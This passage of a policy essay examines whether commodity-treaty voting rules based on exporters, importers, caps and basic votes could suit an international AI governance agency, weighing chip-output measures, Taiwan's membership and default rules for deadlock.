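A four-year average suits coffee because one bad harvest is a poor guide to the next, and the product hardly changes. AI chips, by contrast, follow a steep upward trend. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. The number of wafers grows more slowly. TSMC expected demand for AI accelerator wafers to rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*.

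If a country's share of annual output rises from 10 per cent to 20, 30 and then 40 over four years, its share of average output over those years depends on how fast world output grows.

| Growth in world output | Country's share of the four-year average |
|---|---|
| None, roughly as in coffee | 25% |
| 1.8-fold a year (AI wafers) | 32% |
| 3.3-fold a year (computing power) | 36% |

Fast growth therefore shortens the lag within the average, because the latest year outweighs the others, but it also removes most of the protection averaging is meant to give. With 3.3-fold growth, the last year makes up 70 per cent of the total, so an error in that year's figure has nearly three times the weight it would have in coffee.

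The delay before the figures take effect is harder to avoid. The coffee votes for 2025/26 depend on trade up to December 2024 and apply until September 2026. If chip votes followed the same timetable, computing power produced in 2025 would not affect them until October 2026, even though chipmakers would produce more than twice as much that year as in the previous four years combined. A country that opened its first large factory in January 2025 would wait 21 months for its first proportional vote.

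The agency could use the latest four quarters and recalculate votes twice a year. The votes would then reflect the market more closely, but members would have less time to check the figures and more occasions to argue over them.

### Counting installed chips

The timber agreement's use of forest area suggests a different measure, the AI chips installed in each country. This would measure who can train and run AI systems instead of who can make the hardware, and the leading countries would be different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world total has passed 15 million H100-equivalents.

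Votes based on forest resources have the advantage of changing slowly, because forests do. Shares of installed computing power could change much faster. If the total grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 per cent of it is less than a year old, so a government could change its share almost as quickly as it could change its share of annual purchases.

A stock measure also doesn't settle which country to credit. Epoch AI tracks ownership and notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. *Taiwan at the Core* describes ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as investing heavily in Malaysia and Thailand. If ByteDance owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a company from a third country, then China, Malaysia and the third country could each claim the same chips.

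Installed chips have one practical advantage, which is that large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The chips in Epoch's count need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Inspectors could compare a government's declaration with its power records, but this would reveal less about chips spread across many small sites.

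### Which commodity remedies would help

Conversion factors are the easiest to copy, and Epoch AI already has a working version. The coffee council's rule that old factors stay in force until members agree on new ones would work poorly for AI chips, which change too quickly. The Decoder reports that by January 2026 the new B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10 per cent. A council that had to vote on a factor for each new chip could leave the most important ones uncounted. Writing the calculation into the treaty would be safer, because each chip would then receive a factor automatically.

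Certificates of origin may work better for chips than for coffee, because far fewer places would issue them. The OECD counts only 48 advanced logic factories in the world. A certificate could name the countries where a chip was fabricated and packaged and where its memory came from, and could stay with the chip through every re-export. The agency could check the factory's claims against the packaging company's receipts, though this check would be weaker where the same company fabricates and packages the chip, as TSMC often does.

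The tin council responded to Soviet secrecy by basing the Soviet Union's votes on an unfavourable estimate. An AI agency could similarly use independent estimates of a secretive member's output, basing its votes on the low end of the range and its dues on the high end. That would give the member a reason to disclose its output, if it cared enough about its votes or dues.

These remedies leave open which stage of production should count. An AI agency could follow the timber agreement and reserve separate shares of the producers' votes for design, machines, fabrication, memory and packaging. This would give the Netherlands and South Korea votes for what they contribute, but governments would have to bargain over the size of each share. On the 2025 figures, almost all the votes moved from fabrication to design would go to the United States.

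## Whether exporter and importer voting would suit an AI agency

Even if governments agreed on how to measure chip output, they would still have to decide whether output should determine votes, and whether an AI agency's members divide naturally into two sides, as exporters and importers do in a coffee council. Several proposals give chip-producing states a special role, but none seems to divide votes by chip output alone.

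### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of draft treaties and similar plans, finds that they generally regulate any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation. These thresholds don't determine how many votes a government gets.

Chips can also determine which countries take part. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories negotiate a treaty and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining a similar agency with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

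A passage in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest to a commodity formula. It describes AI chips that would have a built-in processor to enforce rules on what they may compute. States would approve changes to the rules. In one version they would vote and "could have different numbers of votes", but the passage does not tie those numbers to chips. The report favors a version in which a few major states or blocs each have a veto, with smaller states perhaps forming their own bloc.

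*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has no weighted votes. Its executive council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, has the most detailed voting scheme. It proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Four of the project's nine founding members, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, qualify because the chip supply chain depends on them, but votes are allocated by equity. The United States gets 52 per cent and the other eight founders get 15 per cent between them. If the eight split this equally, the Netherlands would have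 less than 2 per cent, even though the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines.

The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out the requirement for founders' agreement. Under that draft, if only founders had votes at the start, the United States would have 52 of 67 voting shares, or 78 per cent, and could make major decisions alone too. With the requirement, it would need the agreement of five other founders.

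Forethought modelled this plan on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The estimate also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. A later treaty capped that share at 40 per cent. Intelsat is a precedent for weighting votes by use of a technology, but it had no separate classes of sellers and buyers.

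All these plans are far from adoption, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals to govern computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation. Meanwhile, governments have set up forums with much wider participation. All 193 UN member states had a place at the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Later that month, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said there that such technology "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A council that gave half its votes to chip producers would let a handful of countries veto any decision.

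### Producers and users of the same chips

A coffee-exporting country usually grows far more than it consumes, and most importing countries grow none. The United States, by contrast, designs AI chips, manufactures some, imports many and uses a very large number.

The commodity treaties put each member in one class, though some members could choose which. In the newest cocoa treaty, a member that exports more cocoa than it imports is an exporter. A cocoa-growing country that imports more than it exports can choose to join the exporters if its production exceeds either its imports or its consumption. Members can also change class on conditions the council sets. A similar rule for chips might let the United States choose its class, depending on how the treaty counted American chip designs.

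The choice would also affect other countries. The next table continues the earlier example, in which six members share the producers' votes according to their capacity for advanced logic chips, up to a maximum of 400 votes each.

| Producing member | Votes if the United States joins the producers | Votes if it joins the users |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 400 | 400 |
| United States | 258 | – |
| China | 123 | 216 |
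| Three others together | 219 | 384 |

If the United States instead joined a class of 20 users and accounted for half of their chip use (an invented figure), the formula would give it 455 votes, which the cap would reduce to 400. It could then block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority on its own, whereas as a producer it would need an ally. The United States would therefore have good reason to join the users, and its move would give China 93 more votes among the producers.

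Giving the United States votes as both an exporter and an importer would reflect its position more accurately, but it would weaken the reason for counting the two classes separately. A distributed majority is supposed to show that two groups with different interests both accept a decision. Britain's colonial ties to tin producers had already blurred the division between the groups, but with chips one government would openly vote in both.

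An agency could instead have more than two voting groups. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, describes such a council at the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining. Important decisions there need two-thirds of the council and a majority in each of four groups. An AI agency might have groups for chip designers, manufacturers, states with large data centres and everyone else. But the United States would belong in the first three, and each added group could block decisions.

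### What the two classes would disagree about

Giving exporters and importers equal votes in the commodity councils protected consumers from a price cartel. If an AI agency set chip prices or production quotas, users would need the same protection. The proposals would instead give it tasks such as limiting training, inspecting sites or controlling who can obtain chips.

A limit on training would not clearly divide producers from users. Chip manufacturers would lose sales, and countries with leading AI companies would lose some of the benefit of the chips they had bought, so both groups might oppose a strict limit. A country with no chip factories and few data centres might support one. It would have few votes in either class, even though an accident with a powerful AI system could harm it as much as any other country.

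Exporter and importer voting represents the two parties to a sale and leaves out third parties. The timber negotiators partly corrected this by giving producers votes for forests as well as exports. Exposure to the risks of AI is harder to measure than forests, which could themselves be measured only imperfectly. Dividing votes by population instead would be a different design altogether.

Voting in two classes suits decisions about inspection better. Countries that produce chips would have to open their factories to inspectors, and countries that use them would have to open their data centres. Each class might want strict checks on the other and light ones on itself, so a rule that needed both majorities could produce a fair exchange. The United States and China would again have both kinds of site.

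A dispute over access to chips would be the closest match to a commodity dispute. Suppose producers proposed to stop selling advanced chips to countries that refused inspection. If the plan also needed a separate majority of users, they could reject it or demand a right of appeal. But a producing state can restrict exports under its own law without a council's approval, and the United States already does. Coffee exporters needed importers to turn away coffee without certificates because there were too many exporters to police one another. Chip producers are few enough to enforce restrictions without their customers' help, so a veto would protect users only from restrictions that producers chose to bring to the council.

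### Blocking by a few chip producers

Taiwan can already veto decisions that need a two-thirds majority in the six-member example, and a narrower measure of output, such as one counting only the most advanced logic chips, would concentrate the votes further. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary by If Anyone Builds It on a draft treaty article, puts TSMC's share of those chips at about 90 per cent. Nearly all of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan.

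Suppose that Taiwan has 90 per cent of the output that counts, a second member has 6 per cent and four others share the rest. The last two figures are invented. The formula gives Taiwan 878 votes. A cap of 400 then moves 478 votes to the other five members, and the usual proportional method gives the second member 60 per cent of them.

| Producing member | Share of output | Votes without a cap | Cap of 400, surplus shared by output | Cap of 400, surplus shared equally |
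|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 90% | 878 | 400 | 400 |
| Second producer | 6% | 63 | 350 | 159 |
| Four others together | 4% | 59 | 250 | 441 |

Under the proportional method, a country with 6 per cent of output gets its own veto over two-thirds decisions. Producers were never this concentrated under the commodity treaties. The cocoa importers are now about as concentrated, but the European Union is exempt from their cap. Sharing the surplus equally would prevent that second veto, but countries that make hardly any advanced chips would then hold almost half the producers' votes.

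*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that when every major state must approve a new safety rule, the state most willing to take risks largely determines how strict the rules can be. The same applies to any producer with a blocking share, and there is no reason to expect a government to be especially careful about how others use chips just because its country makes them.

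Some indispensable countries would have no veto. The Netherlands would have no votes for fabrication, so it would have power over the industry but none in the council. Côte d'Ivoire was in a similar position in cocoa while it stayed outside the 1980 agreement.

### Taiwan's membership

Taiwan, which would hold the most producers' votes, is not a member of the United Nations and might not be able to join the agency. A treaty could avoid the question of whether Taiwan is a state by admitting customs territories, which are areas with their own customs laws.

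The newest cocoa treaty is a poor model for this. It uses customs territories to measure trade, not as members, and combines them when a member has more than one. China claims Taiwan as part of its territory, so if an AI agency copied this wording, China could argue that Taiwan's factories counted towards Chinese votes. If that argument succeeded, China's votes in the example would rise from 123 to the cap of 400. The United States would have about 325, just short of a blocking share.

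The World Trade Organization is a better precedent. It admits customs territories that control their own trade policy, and Taiwan joined on that basis in 2002, soon after China. But each WTO member has one vote, and members normally decide by consensus, so accepting Taiwan did not require China to accept that Taiwan should have more votes than China. In the six-member example, Taiwan would have more than three times as many votes as China.

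Taiwan could also accept inspections without becoming a member. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement that also includes the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a similar arrangement for chips. This would solve the inspection problem, but Taiwan would have no vote on the rules it followed. The votes for its output would pass to the other producers, which would give the United States a veto.

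Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, but would let it join later as "Chinese Taipei". This compromise may be sensible for a project that gives votes for investment, but it would make little sense for a council meant to give votes for making chips.

Taiwan might want to join an AI agency and be unable to. The commodity agreements offer no close parallel, because the large states missing from their councils had chosen to stay out.

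### The best case for the design

The design still has three attractions. It gives influence to the states whose membership an agency most needs, requires a separate majority among chip users, and adjusts votes as the industry changes without a new negotiation.

Weighted votes probably help to bring powerful states in, as Forethought's review of voting structures concludes. The review links the American absence from the Seabed Authority to the Authority's refusal to adopt weighted voting. The American share in Intelsat could never fall below 50.5 per cent under the first agreements. A commodity council with a cap would offer the United States much less, 258 of the producers' votes in the example, though it might get a veto as a user.

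The United States left the coffee organisation twice despite its large vote, so a large vote does not guarantee that a state will stay. Commodity members stayed when the agreement gave them something they wanted, such as a better price or a steadier supply. Forethought's proposal has a stronger inducement to stay than votes, because it would exclude countries from AI-related trade if they broke its limits on training. If that threat worked, it would also work with a different division of votes.

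The history of these agreements gives better support to requiring a majority among users. Tin consumers held down the price range in the late 1970s, and coffee importers could reject any quota. But this requirement protects small users only if large ones share their interests. The European Union alone decides the result among cocoa importers, and the United States and China could dominate the users in an AI agency in the same way. The cap on votes would help, as it does among coffee importers, because the largest user would need another user's support to win a vote.

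The strongest argument for exporter and importer voting is that a rule adjusts countries' votes as their trade changes. Brazil's share of the coffee votes fell as other countries' exports grew, and Brazil could not use its veto to keep its old share. Members of the International Monetary Fund, by contrast, need 85 per cent of the votes to change the quotas that determine voting power, and Forethought notes that the United States alone can block such a change. If an AI agency fixed its voting shares in 2026, they could be outdated within a few years and similarly hard to change.

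But automatic updating works properly only if the agency doesn't control what it counts. An AI agency that restricted chip production, or limited how many chips each country could buy, would create the same circle as the coffee quotas. The tin rule that ignored periods of export control would break the circle, but only by freezing the producers' votes. Freezing votes was tolerable for mines, but chip factories can change a country's share of output much faster than mines can.

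### Caps, basic votes and majorities

A lower cap on votes would stop any single producer from blocking a two-thirds decision. With a cap of 300, as in the first cocoa agreement, Taiwan and the United States would each have 300 votes in the six-member example, China would have about 144, and the other three together would have about 256. Any two of Taiwan, the United States and China could still block a decision.

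*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that major states would insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise pass a rule that slowed down the chips or models one state mainly used. (It says that when *k* of *n* votes are enough to pass a rule, a state needs *n* − *k* to block one. The correct figure is *n* − *k* + 1, because a state with only *n* − *k* votes leaves the others with the *k* they need.) The commodity record is more encouraging, since Ghana joined the cocoa agreement under a cap that left it short of a veto, and Malaysia stayed in the tin council without a veto of its own over prices. But neither country was deciding whether to let rivals limit a technology with military uses.

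The rules for basic votes would need to be adapted, because the commodity treaties were written for a few dozen members. If 188 countries joined an AI agency as users, giving each five basic votes would use 940 of the class's 1,000 votes. A country with half of all chip use would have only 35 votes. The 1983 coffee agreement's limit of 150 basic votes per class would not help, because it is too low to give each country even one.

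The simplest solution is to give each class 10,000 votes. Five basic votes for each of the 188 users would then take 9.4 per cent of the total, close to the tenth that the first cocoa agreement set aside. The country with half of all use would have 4,535 votes before any cap. This would restore the weight of large users but leave most countries with almost no influence. The negotiators would have to choose how much of the total to share equally, and the commodity treaties contain no principle for deciding this.

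An AI agency could more easily borrow the practice of requiring different majorities for different decisions. The Sixth Tin Agreement lowered the majority for restricting exports as the buffer stock filled, so the council could act more easily as the danger grew. Intelsat instead lowered the requirement when members were deadlocked. Some important decisions at first needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, but after 60 days they needed only another 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

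An AI agency could lower the majority needed to tighten limits as risks rose, but it would need a trigger as easy to measure as a stock of tin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits the computation used in training because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Installed computing power could serve as the trigger for the same reason, though it would miss dangers that came from better methods rather than more chips.

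The First Tin Agreement's rule on exchange rates might be more useful. It let either class suspend the buffer stock's operations without the other's consent. An AI agency could let either producers or users order a short pause in the largest training runs, and require a majority of each class to extend it. Each class would then have some protection against the other's delay. A government whose companies were ahead would worry that rivals might order pauses to catch up, so the treaty would have to limit how often either class could order one.

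### What happens when the council cannot decide

A veto is most useful to whoever benefits from the status quo. When the tin council failed to agree, its manager went on buying tin, so deadlock increased the danger. An AI agency would need a default that reduces the danger when its members cannot agree.

The draft superintelligence treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and the ban has no expiry date. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can tighten the limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country can therefore restore the earlier limit by withholding approval, much as tin producers could restart purchases at the next review, although the treaty's earlier limit is already strict.

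With rules built into chips, the default could be automatic. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a system in which each set of rules expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and the chips lock if no update replaces it. This is safe in one sense, but a state could threaten to shut down everyone's AI chips by refusing to approve an update unless the others gave it what it wanted. A state that had secretly found a way around the lock would have even more to gain from refusing.

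The report therefore suggests letting a majority of the approving states extend the existing rules while negotiations continue. Alternatively, expired chips could switch to stricter rules that still allowed small computations and perhaps most ordinary uses of AI. In a council with two classes, a simple majority in each could extend the rules and two-thirds in each could change them. If each state's votes were capped below 500, no single state could then force a shutdown, though a majority of either class still could.

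The fallback rules would probably suit safety better than an extension, because the existing rules may have become dangerous. But they would be harder to negotiate. Like tin producers with the floor price, countries with large AI industries would want to know that others could not end their right to train new models by refusing to agree. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also finds that enforcement through hardware does not yet work well enough to support a treaty. Until it does, a safe default would be a legal promise that each government had to enforce against its own companies.
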